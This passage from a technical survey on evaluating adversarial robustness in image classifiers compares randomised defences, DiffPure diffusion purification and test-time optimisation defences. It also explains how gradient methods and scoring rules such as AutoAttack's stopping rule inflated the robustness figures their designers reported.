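AutoAttack did poorly partly because it stops attacking an image after one wrong answer. By that count, the defence's accuracy on Imagenette was 77.34% under the standard version of AutoAttack. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran the defence again on the same altered images and averaged over ten runs, its accuracy was 85.46%, because the model had misclassified many of the images only once, by chance.

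The random defence gives some protection on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network has 0% robust accuracy. But it did worse on both datasets than a deterministic network with adversarial training, which had 45.30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 37.10% on Imagenette.

### What training takes away

A network that was not trained on rotated or noisy images classifies them badly, so designers usually train it on images that the defence has already changed. The network learns to give the same answer whatever the random settings, a property that Gao and colleagues call invariance. If the network were perfectly invariant, the random change would not affect its answers, and an attacker could ignore the change. Gao and colleagues therefore expected robustness to fall as invariance rises, and they proved this in a simple case.

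Each input in their example is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The plain classifier uses only the sign of the input. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. At first the classifier's threshold stays at 0. Training then moves it to 1, and finally a majority vote removes the remaining noise. The table gives the results in per cent for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a perturbation limit of 0.5.

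| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Share of correct inputs that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| With noise, before training | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| With noise, after training | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| With noise, after training, majority vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. By this measure, the noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears step by step as the classifier learns to ignore it. The last column counts all inputs, as RobustBench does, and shows the reverse. The noise lowers the figure by eight points at first, and training and voting only recover those points. The random classifier is never more robust than the plain one in RobustBench's sense.

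Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments on Imagenette, where they took a vote over 500 runs for every prediction. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to the inputs of a standard network. Training on transformed images raised the accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen wrong class before training, but succeeded much more often afterwards. These success rates also exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack, so part of the apparent robustness before training comes from the same way of counting. Gao and colleagues themselves attribute that robustness to errors that the randomness causes.

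### When a random classifier can be better

Randomness can still make a model more robust. Suppose an image has a single pixel of value 0.5, and an attacker can change that value by at most 0.1. Classifier A answers "dog" below 0.42, classifier B answers "dog" above 0.58, and each otherwise gives the correct answer, "cat". The attacker can fool either classifier, so each has a robust accuracy of 0 on this image. But no single change fools both, so if the model picks A or B by a coin flip on each run, the attacker succeeds at most half the time.

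Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this advantage the matching penny gap, after a game in which two players try to outguess each other's choice of heads or tails. For one image, it is the share of classifiers that an attacker can fool separately, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool at once. They proved that

$$\text{random model's robust accuracy} = \text{classifiers' average robust accuracy} + \text{average gap},$$

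with single-run scoring. The example has an average of 0 and a gap of one half. To beat its best member, a random model needs a gap larger than the difference between the best member and the average. The three networks that Boytsov and colleagues combined were too similar for this, since one perturbation fooled them all.

The gap also measures how much the attacker loses by not knowing the random draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a transfer attack, because the attacker builds the perturbation against an average over many draws and then faces a new one. An attacker who knew the draw in advance could attack the one classifier it produces, and the gap would vanish. But a real attacker usually can't know the draw, so a test that reveals it measures robustness to a stronger attacker than the model would usually face.

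With only two classes, a deterministic model can always do at least as well as a random one. In the coin-flip example, we could build two deterministic models that run both classifiers every time. One answers "cat" if either classifier does, and the other only if both do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the random model's robust accuracy is the average of these two models' robust accuracies, so the better one is at least as robust. On the image above, one deterministic model scores 1 and the other 0, and the coin flip scores one half. But each deterministic model has to run two networks instead of one.

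This result fails with three or more classes. For example, an attacker might be able to turn any two of three images, a cat, a dog and a bird, into the same picture within the limit, but not all three. A deterministic classifier gives each shared picture one label. If it labels the cat correctly under every attack, it mislabels the dog and the bird at the pictures they each share with the cat, so it can be robust on at most one of the three images. A random classifier can choose either of the two possible labels with equal probability at each shared picture, which gives each image a one-half probability of being labeled correctly under attack.

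The random classifier's advantage depends on scoring it on a single run. An attacker with two attempts reduces its score from one half to one quarter, which is below the deterministic classifier's one third. A majority vote makes the classifier deterministic, which limits its score to one third. The three-image example works with the $\ell_2$ limit but not with the $\ell_\infty$ limit, because the regions that $\ell_\infty$ allows are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point. A ring of five images, where each image's region overlaps only those of its two neighbours, works with both limits. The best deterministic classifier then scores 40% and a random one scores 50%.

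*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies three conditions on the arrangement of the data that are necessary for randomness to help, and constructs several cases where it helps considerably. It isn't clear that such cases matter on RobustBench, where the perturbation limits are small enough that an attacker should rarely be able to turn photographs from two classes into the same picture. If randomness helps there, the more likely reason is that the networks we can train are imperfect in different ways.

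Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that even with two classes, for every deterministic classifier there is a random mixture that does better. Their proof assumes an attacker who is penalised for changing images, and so leaves an image alone when the attack can't succeed. RobustBench's attacker has no such penalty, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Pinot and colleagues also trained a mixture that kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that such mixtures are more vulnerable than their designers had claimed, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues list this training method among those that later work found inadequate.

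### Fixing the random seed

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible. In their argument about retries, they compare a random model with a copy that uses the same fixed noise for every image. The two have the same expected accuracy on a single attempt. If the random model classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, it is correct on all $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$, while the fixed copy gives the same answer every time.

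They checked this with a model that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and grouped the results into votes. The random model's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original defence used, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same.

An attacker who knows the fixed noise could exploit it, so Lucas and colleagues also attacked three defences with PGD, with and without a fixed seed. For the vote over noisy copies, the two versions were equally robust from about five copies upwards. For a defence based on an energy model, which moves a noisy image towards more typical ones, they were nearly identical throughout. The exception was a diffusion-based defence, which kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88%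 with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic part. The 21-point gap between one fixed pattern and fresh noise could be a real benefit of randomness or just the result of a noisier attack, and PGD results alone aren't enough to tell which.

A fixed seed also makes testing easier. Lucas and colleagues propose a grid search over a small slice, of one to six dimensions, of the allowed perturbations. If the grid search finds adversarial perturbations that PGD misses in the same slice, the model probably has masked gradients. On k-winners-take-all, the grid search broke 95% of the images that any method broke, and a single run of PGD broke 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. If the model were random, the evaluator would have to run it many times at every grid point.

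Some designers use randomness specifically against attacks that see only the model's scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor. This makes the scores unreliable but leaves the predicted class the same, so retrying doesn't help the attacker. Square Attack, averaging several queries at each step, succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier random defence and 70% against two others. The random factor still lowered this attack's success rate by at least about 45%. The defence may be useful against attackers who can't see the weights, but in RobustBench's white-box setting the attacker can leave the factor out, and the model is then exactly as robust as it was without the defence.

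Designers who want to keep the benefit of many random draws can use a general method from *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024): draw $t$ sets of random settings in advance, run the classifier with each, and return the majority answer. The resulting model is deterministic, so it satisfies RobustBench's second condition, but every run and every gradient takes $t$ times as much computation. The designer should average the logits instead of counting votes, because a vote count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

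## Removing perturbations with a diffusion model

Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to repair it before classification. Random defences that only add noise leave the classifier with a worse image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later evaluators measured about 46% under the same perturbation limit, and below 17.19% when they counted an image as correct only if it was classified correctly on every one of several runs.

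### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. People mostly use it to generate pictures. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and after about 1,000 steps a new image remains. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses only the last tenth of this process:

1. Shrink the image $x$ slightly and add noise in one go: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $t = 100$.
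2. Remove the noise over 100 steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier that has had no adversarial training.

With the usual noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.897, so DiffPure multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Pixel values run from −1 to 1 here, so the attacker's limit of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about five times the largest perturbation allowed.

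The noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the network, which was trained only on natural images, restores the picture without it. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows. But the theorem holds for any two sets of images, so the distributions of cat and dog photographs also move closer together. Too much noise erases the class along with the perturbation, and the theorem doesn't establish whether any noise level removes only the perturbation.

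We can calculate the effect exactly when each "image" is a single number, a case that Nie and colleagues used to check their gradients. Suppose the denoiser is perfect and clean inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If the noise stays the same, changing the input by 0.063 changes the result by only 0.005, whereas drawing new noise for each run changes it by about 0.1. If clean inputs instead have a standard deviation of 1, the same change in the input changes the result by 0.056, almost the full amount. A diffusion model removes changes that are rare in natural images but keeps those that look like ordinary variation.

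DiffPure clearly breaks RobustBench's rule against randomness, since it draws noise at the start and again during denoising. It is less clear whether it contains an "optimization loop". No step minimises a loss that the designer wrote down, but each one moves the image towards images that are more probable under the diffusion model. AutoAttack's check for loops would probably not flag DiffPure, because a diffusion model doesn't need PyTorch's gradient functions. However, the long computation still causes the trouble that the rule was meant to avoid.

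### Computing a gradient through a hundred steps

An attacker using PGD on the whole pipeline has to differentiate through 100 runs of a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the output of every layer in every run, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of runs. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons why earlier attacks failed on these defences: high memory use, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over so many runs. Evaluators have dealt with the memory problem in four ways.

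- **BPDA** skips the purifier on the backward pass and treats it as the identity function.
- **The adjoint method** stores only the final image. It then solves a second equation that runs the denoising in reverse and reconstructs each earlier image together with its gradient. Memory use stays constant, but the reconstruction is only as good as the numerical solver.
- **A surrogate process** removes the same total amount of noise in a few large steps. The attacker backpropagates through this shorter process and uses its gradient as a stand-in.
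- **Checkpointing** stores the image after each step but none of the network's internal values. On the way back, the program reruns one step at a time to recover those values. For CIFAR-10, 100 stored images take up about 1.2 megabytes. The gradient is exact apart from rounding, and the price is that every step runs twice.

BPDA worked very well on the front end that Boytsov and colleagues trained because that front end barely changed the image, whereas DiffPure changes it a lot. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that attacked images lay at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.08 from the clean ones, and that purification increased the distance to 3.64. The identity function is therefore a poor substitute for DiffPure, which still had an accuracy of 81.40% under BPDA.

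Nie and colleagues therefore chose the adjoint method. They had some grounds for trusting it: in the one-number case, its gradient approached the exact one as they shrank the solver's steps, and steps ten times smaller hardly changed robust accuracy on the real model. But the one-number case has a smooth formula in place of a neural network, and a stable robust accuracy doesn't show that the gradient is right.

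### From 70.64% to about 46%

The original evaluation used 512 CIFAR-10 test images, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Nie and colleagues ran both the standard and the random version of AutoAttack, averaged 20 gradients per step, and reported the lower robust accuracy, 70.64%. On the same images, the best adversarially trained network of that size without extra training data reached 65.24%.

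They also ran Square Attack by itself, which left accuracy at 85.42%. Since this attack doesn't use gradients and did worse than AutoAttack, they concluded that DiffPure was insensitive to gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles showed that this check is unreliable for a random model.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, kept the attack the same and changed the gradient method. Accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients was 74.38% when the gradients came from the adjoint method and 46.84% when they came from a surrogate process, a difference of 27.5 points that can only come from the gradients. The adjoint method also gave a misleading result for SODEF, a defence built on a neural ODE. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with ordinary backpropagation. The underlying classifier had 53.69%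 without the defence, so SODEF lowered accuracy by about four points when it had seemed to raise it by that much. RobustBench's rule about loops doesn't exclude neural ODEs, so this error could also affect models that meet all three conditions.

Two further evaluations used checkpointing to compute exact gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) tested 1,024 images, and *ADBM* (Li, Sun et al., 2024) tested 512 images three times. Each evaluation used a single run of the defence to decide whether an attack succeeded. Every figure below is for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

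| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient method | Gradients averaged per step | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 20 | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 20 | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84 |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | Exact | 1 | 69.04 |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | Exact | 10 | 55.96 |
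| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps | Exact | 20 | 48.93 |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps | Exact | 20 | 45.83 |

The last row and Lee and Kim's surrogate result apparently come from different classifiers, so the one-point gap between them understates the gain. Li and colleagues compare their result with the original paper's 71.29%, which is for a larger network, the WideResNet-70-16, and give 51.13% as Lee and Kim's corresponding figure. On the larger network, then, moving from the surrogate to exact gradients and a thorough PGD attack lowered robust accuracy by about five points.

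Even with exact gradients, an attack needs enough steps and enough gradients per step. With 20 steps and one gradient per step, Liu and colleagues measured 69.04%, close to the original claim. Averaging ten gradients lowered the score by 13 points, and a longer attack with 20 gradients per step lowered it by another seven. Li and colleagues then doubled the number of gradients, which gave 45.64%, and separately doubled the number of steps, which gave 46.16%. Both scores were within the variation between their runs. This suggests that the attack was near its limit, although going from 20 to 40 gradients reduces the noise in the average by less than a third.

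Evaluators didn't do this at once because it takes so much computation. An attack with 200 steps and 20 gradients per step purifies each image 4,000 times, so the diffusion model runs 400,000 times per image, and checkpointing doubles that, not counting the backward pass. On ImageNet, the same attack took Liu and colleagues about seven days on eight graphics processors for 1,024 images. It lowered robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 to 35.31%, compared with 46.92% under the shorter attack, so the ImageNet score may fall further.

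None of the fall from 70.64% to about 46% comes from a stricter definition of success. DiffPure had appeared to beat the best comparable adversarially trained network by five points, but by Lee and Kim's figure for the same classifier, it was 18 points behind.

### The images that AutoAttack gives up on

In the table, accuracy with the same surrogate gradients was 63.60% under AutoAttack and only 46.84% under plain PGD, although AutoAttack is meant to be the stronger test. Liu and colleagues traced this to AutoAttack's rule of ending the attack on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it once. AutoAttack then keeps the current version of the image, which can even be the unperturbed original.

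Suppose DiffPure classifies an image correctly on 90% of runs, and a full attack would reduce this to 30%. On AutoAttack's first run, the model misclassifies 10% of the original images, and AutoAttack returns these unaltered. If the evaluator then runs the model again on all the returned images, the expected accuracy is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36$, six points higher than under the full attack. The same thing can happen after each of AutoAttack's component attacks.

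The same rule lowered the score from 90% to 59% in the earlier example because AutoAttack's own count includes every chance failure. In a fresh run on the returned images, most of those failures become correct answers again, so the score is too high.

Liu and colleagues' correction judges each candidate image by 20 runs instead of one. They tested it on DiffPure and on two variants with a smaller diffusion model. One variant, DDPM, adds fresh noise during denoising, as DiffPure does. The other, DDIM, adds noise only at the start, so its denoising is deterministic.

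| Purifier | AutoAttack, original (%) | AutoAttack, corrected (%) | PGD, 20 steps, 10 gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11 | 56.25 | 55.96 |
| DDPM | 57.81 | 46.88 | 48.63 |
| DDIM | 50.20 | 40.62 | 44.73 |

The correction lowers AutoAttack's scores by six to eleven points, to the level of PGD's or slightly below. This makes AutoAttack usable on these models, but it is still slow. Testing the DDPM variant took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as with PGD, and Liu and colleagues went back to PGD for the rest of their experiments.

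### Requiring the right answer on every run

The two most recent attacks combine changes to the gradient with a stricter test. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging gradients over all noise draws can weaken an attack. In the coin-flip model from the previous section, the two classifiers' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel, so an attack that follows the average gradient makes no progress, although an attack on either classifier alone would succeed half the time.

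DiffHammer tries to avoid this by choosing which draws to attack. At each step, it estimates which noise draws a single perturbation could fool at once, gives their gradients more weight and largely ignores the others. To save computation, it computes each draw's gradient only as far back as the purified image. It then combines these gradients and backpropagates the result through one representative purification, so each step needs only one long backward pass, however many draws it uses.

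Wang and colleagues score the attacked images in two ways: by the average accuracy over repeated runs, and by the share of images that the defence gets right on all of ten runs. Their results for DiffPure at a limit of 4/255, half the usual one, separate the effect of the attack from that of the criterion:

| Attack on DiffPure, limit 4/255 | Average over runs (%) | Right on every run (%) |
|---|---|---|
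| None | 90.98 | 76.56 |
| BPDA | 76.27 | 40.82 |
| PGD | 69.80 | 41.02 |
| DiffHammer | 66.62 | 35.16 |

Replacing PGD with DiffHammer lowers the average score by three points and the strict score by six. Switching from the average to the strict score lowers the result under DiffHammer by 31 points. The strict criterion also lowers DiffPure's score by 14 points when there is no attack, because it counts ordinary mistakes too. Reporting a strict score without this baseline exaggerates the attack's effect.

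For 46.3% of the attacked images at 8/255, DiffPure was right in some of ten runs and wrong in others. A test that runs the defence only once counts each of these images as right or wrong by chance. According to Wang and colleagues, a single run overstates the ten-run score by 17.9 points.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in every earlier implementation of checkpointing for these defences, including DiffHammer's. They wrote a corrected version that purifies many copies of an image in parallel, which let them average up to 128 gradients per step on CIFAR-10. With these gradients, AutoAttack did much better than earlier attacks even under the single-run criterion. When they scored the defence on several runs per image, its robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%, lower than Wang and colleagues had found. Judging by the table above, most of the gap between this figure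 and the 46% from the single-run tests probably comes from the criterion, but the better gradients also contribute.

The two papers disagree about how to attack. Kassis and colleagues report that the special techniques in DiffHammer and DiffAttack make an attack weaker than a standard one with correct gradients. Perhaps noisy or faulty gradients, which would also point in conflicting directions, partly caused the cancellation that Wang and colleagues describe. The coin-flip example shows that cancellation can occur even with correct gradients, but not how common it is in DiffPure.

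Kassis and colleagues also tried to repair the defence by purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. This kept part of the robustness against perturbations with a norm limit. They then reduced the voting version's robust accuracy to about zero with a different kind of perturbation, which changes neighbouring pixels together in broad, smooth patterns. *TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 0.0% for the same attack on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, though on only 64 images. The attack limits the visible change to the image by a perceptual measure and doesn't keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Its results therefore aren't comparable with the other figures for DiffPure or with RobustBench scores, although they would matter to anyone who wanted to use the defence.

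### Randomness, compression or purification

Researchers also disagree about why DiffPure keeps any robustness. Nie and colleagues attributed it to the removal of the perturbation, but one of their own experiments already suggested that randomness mattered. Robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones.

The fresh noise had mainly protected DiffPure from a weaker attack. When Li and colleagues used exact gradients, they measured 45.83% for random denoising and 41.21% for deterministic denoising, so the gap shrank from 31 points to less than five.

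Liu and colleagues tested the role of randomness by telling the attacker which noise the model would draw. They used the DDPM variant, which adds noise both at the start and during denoising:

| What the attacker knows about the noise | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.27 |
| The noise at the start | 45.41 |
| The noise during denoising | 35.25 |
| All of it | 16.80 |

If the initial noise drowned out the perturbation as intended, knowing how the model would draw the rest of the noise shouldn't help the attacker so much. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence relies mainly on randomness to keep attackers away from the most effective direction, and that it can be weak at purifying. They say its loss rises steeply in that direction, whereas the loss of an adversarially trained network is fairly flat in every direction.

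*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from a similar experiment. Robust accuracy was 71.9% under PGD, 59.3% with averaged gradients and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. Purification moves the image further from its original state, so the remaining 23.7% can't come from restoring it. The study proposes instead that the diffusion model compresses the space around each image. With fixed noise, purification shrank a set of slightly different versions of an image from an average radius of 1.00 to 0.24. With fresh noise on each run, the results spread out to 3.28.

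The one-number example behaves the same way. Fixed noise pulls all nearby inputs towards one point, which isn't the clean input, and a new noise draw moves that point. Pulling the inputs together protects the classifier because they are then less likely to lie on both sides of a decision boundary.

If this explanation is right, more compression should mean more robustness against an attacker who knows the noise. The study tested three ways of running the diffusion model for 100 steps. Robust accuracy was 10.9% for the one that reduced distances to 28% of their original size, 23.7% for the one that reduced them to 23%, and 34.9% for the one that reduced them to 20%. Running each for 150 steps compressed the images more and raised all three scores. The results followed a single curve across methods, which is better evidence than one favourable comparison. The explanation also fits the attack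 with smooth patterns. Compression acts mainly on changes that take an image away from natural ones, and *TARO* describes smooth perturbations as closer to natural image statistics, so the diffusion model is more likely to leave them in.

The harder disagreement is about the share of robustness that disappears when the attacker knows the noise, which *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* treats as gradient masking. But a random model can have a real advantage, as the coin-flip model does, if no single perturbation works for most draws. The drop from 47.27% to 16.80% could therefore mean either that averaged gradients fail to find a perturbation that fools most draws, or that no such perturbation exists.

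Liu and colleagues argue that the advantage is partly real. They fixed 128 sets of noise, gave the attacker all of them, and computed one perturbation from the average gradient. It raised the loss much less than a perturbation made for a single set. But their attack took only one step and could easily have missed a better perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that perturbations made for two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08. That low correlation doesn't rule out a third perturbation that would have worked for both draws.

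The images that fool DiffPure on only some runs are better evidence for a real advantage, because a strong attack produced them. The partial success of majority voting also supports this. However, voting looks good partly because it is being compared with a defence that must never fail. When Du and colleagues compared averaging with a single run, averaging lowered robust accuracy.

Kassis and colleagues reject the purification account. They prove that an attack with gradients through the whole pipeline steers the denoising process, so its output no longer follows the distribution of natural images. They describe this in their theorem as the attacker changing the diffusion model's parameters, but the weights never change during an attack. The result therefore shows little more than that the diffusion model, like other neural networks, has adversarial perturbations of its own. That is still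 a fair objection to the original argument, which assumed that the denoiser would work correctly on any input.

If purification is weak because the diffusion model has never seen an attacked image, training it on such images should help. Li and colleagues trained theirs to go from noisy attacked images directly to clean ones, and gained 4.4 points on average over DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues added adversarial perturbations to the noise during training. DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 62.11% under PGD, but only from 56.25% to 58.20% under the corrected AutoAttack. They also raised robust accuracy under PGD to 59.77% by adding more randomness to the denoising steps, but this did not improve purification, and it lowered accuracy on unattacked images by four points.

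## Defences that optimise while they classify

Before classifying each image, some defences run an optimisation loop on the image or the network to minimise a specified loss. RobustBench's third rule excludes these defences. DiffPure also runs a long computation on every image, but its designers did not specify a loss for it to minimise.

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) argued for this kind of defence. An attacker who can adapt has an advantage over a static model, so the paper's defence, dent, adapts too. It adjusts both the model and the input to lower the entropy of the predictions, making the model more certain of its answers. Wang and colleagues reported that dent added more than 20 points to the robust accuracy of leading CIFAR-10 defences under AutoAttack.

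A year later, Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine other defences that adapt at test time in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). Evan Shelhamer, one of dent's designers, was a co-author. Every score was lower than the defence's designers had reported, and adapting at test time never made an already robust network more robust.

### Changing the image or changing the network

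Seven of the nine defences change the image before classifying it. Shi and colleagues (2020) adjust it until the network gives similar outputs for two transformed copies. Mao and colleagues (2021) also compare transformed copies and contrast them with a set of other images. Hwang and colleagues (2021) train a second network to recognise attacked images, then alter the input until that network's output is closer to "clean". Qian and colleagues (2021) do much the same in a single step.

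Wu and colleagues (2021) raise the loss for all classes at once, expecting this to change a wrong answer more easily than a right one. Alfarra and colleagues (2022) do nearly the opposite by increasing the network's confidence in its first answer. Yoon and colleagues (2021) add noise and remove it with a trained network, as DiffPure does, but in only ten steps.

The remaining two defences act inside the network. Chen and colleagues (2021) add an offset to each layer's output and optimise the offsets for each image so that the activations fit a simplified description learned from training images. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Kang, Song and colleagues pass the network's features through a differential equation that should settle at a stable point. This is SODEF, the neural ODE defence that Lee and Kim also tested.

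### What a loop does to the gradient

Suppose a defence lowers some loss $g$ by gradient descent before it classifies. Each round computes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla g(x_k),$$

and an attacker who backpropagates through $N$ rounds needs

$$\frac{\partial x_N}{\partial x_0} = (I - \eta H_{N-1})\cdots(I - \eta H_1)(I - \eta H_0),$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ at $x_k$. An attack on an ordinary network needs only first derivatives. For a CIFAR-10 image, each $H_k$ has about 9.4 million entries. Software can avoid writing them out, but it still has to differentiate a computation that already contains a backward pass.

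The product can also become too small or too large to be useful. In a direction where the second derivative is $h$, each round multiplies the gradient by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta = 0.1$, then over the 40 rounds that Mao and colleagues use, the gradient shrinks almost to zero when $h = 5$ and grows by a factor of about eleven million when $h = 25$.

Several of the nine defences use PGD as their loop, and PGD takes its steps from the sign of the gradient. The derivative of the sign function is zero except where the function jumps, so software treats every factor in the product as $I$. The attacker then gets the classifier's gradient at the final image, as if the loop had added a fixed pattern to the input. BPDA with the identity function gives the same result. This gradient is inaccurate when the loop reacts to the attack. If the attacker lowers a pixel by 0.03 and the loop raises it back by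 0.03, the true derivative of the final pixel with respect to the input pixel is 0, but the computed one is 1.

### Nine scores, re-tested

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for every defence except Chen and colleagues', which has a limit of 2/255. The last column compares the time each defence takes to classify an image with the time the static model takes.

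| Defence | Changes | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | Input | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Wu and colleagues | Input | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Mao and colleagues | Input | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Kang and colleagues | Model | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Hwang and colleagues | Input | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
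| Yoon and colleagues | Input | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Qian and colleagues | Input | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Chen and colleagues | Model | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Shi and colleagues | Input | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |

The first five defences start from an adversarially trained network. One leaves its robust accuracy unchanged, and four lower it by between 1.0 and 5.5 points. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so a gap of one or two points is only ten or twenty images, and it is safer to conclude that the defences don't help than that they do harm. Still, both columns are upper bounds, and attacks on static networks are much better developed, so future attacks are more likely to lower the defended scores than the static ones.

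The other four start from networks with little or no robustness. Only Yoon and colleagues' defence adds much.

The "reported" figure for Chen and colleagues needs a qualification. Their paper gives 50%, but they hadn't published their trained networks or all their settings, so Croce, Gowal and colleagues trained their own network. They got 34.5% when they repeated the original test on it.

### The neural ODE, and a test on clean images

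SODEF uses the features from an adversarially trained network as the starting point $z(0)$ of a differential equation. A numerical solver integrates the equation up to time 5, and the last layers classify the result. Kang and colleagues trained the equation to have stable equilibrium points, so that features starting near one stay near it. A small perturbation should then fade.

A single feature shows what this can and can't achieve. Let a positive value mean "cat" and a negative one "dog", and let the feature follow

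$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3 ,$$

which has stable points at 1 and −1. A feature that starts at 0.20 ends at 0.9995, and one that starts at 0.15 ends at 0.9990. The equation has almost erased the difference. But a feature that starts at −0.1 ends at −0.998, so an attack that moves the score of the three-pixel cat from 0.2 to −0.1 works as well as before. The boundary is still at zero. What has changed is the gradient, which at 0.20 is more than 170 times smaller than it was.

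PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a smaller gradient wouldn't stop it by itself. The solver may also contribute to PGD's failure. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found that solvers with automatic step sizes mask gradients and make PGD fail. The same networks did not withstand SPSA, which uses no gradients. One of the solvers in that study, DOPRI5, is a fifth-order Runge-Kutta method, as is SODEF's solver, so the same effect probably contributes to SODEF's scores.

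Kang and colleagues did include a transfer attack, which doesn't depend on SODEF's gradients. They ran AutoAttack on the plain network and tested the resulting images on SODEF. This should have revealed the problem, but AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds.

The plain network classifies about 85 of 100 images correctly, and 54 of those survive AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore returns 69 images unchanged, 15 because the network already got them wrong and 54 because the attack failed. Only the other 31 are perturbed. If SODEF classifies the 54 correctly, it scores 54% on unperturbed images alone, and every perturbed image it gets right raises the score further. The test can therefore hardly ever show that a defence has made the network worse.

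The 31 perturbed images are also weak attacks. AutoAttack stops at the first misclassification, so most of them lie just across the decision boundary, and a slight change to the network may correct their classification.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead ran APGD on every image for 100 iterations with each of three losses. They kept the perturbations with the highest loss, whether or not these fooled the static model. This made a large difference, and they found the same error in the evaluations of two other defences. In each row below, the attacker builds the perturbations on the static model and tests them on the defended one.

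| Defence | Static model | AutoAttack library's default output | Perturbations with the highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, $\ell_\infty$ limit | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| Kang and colleagues, $\ell_2$ limit | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | 63.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 |

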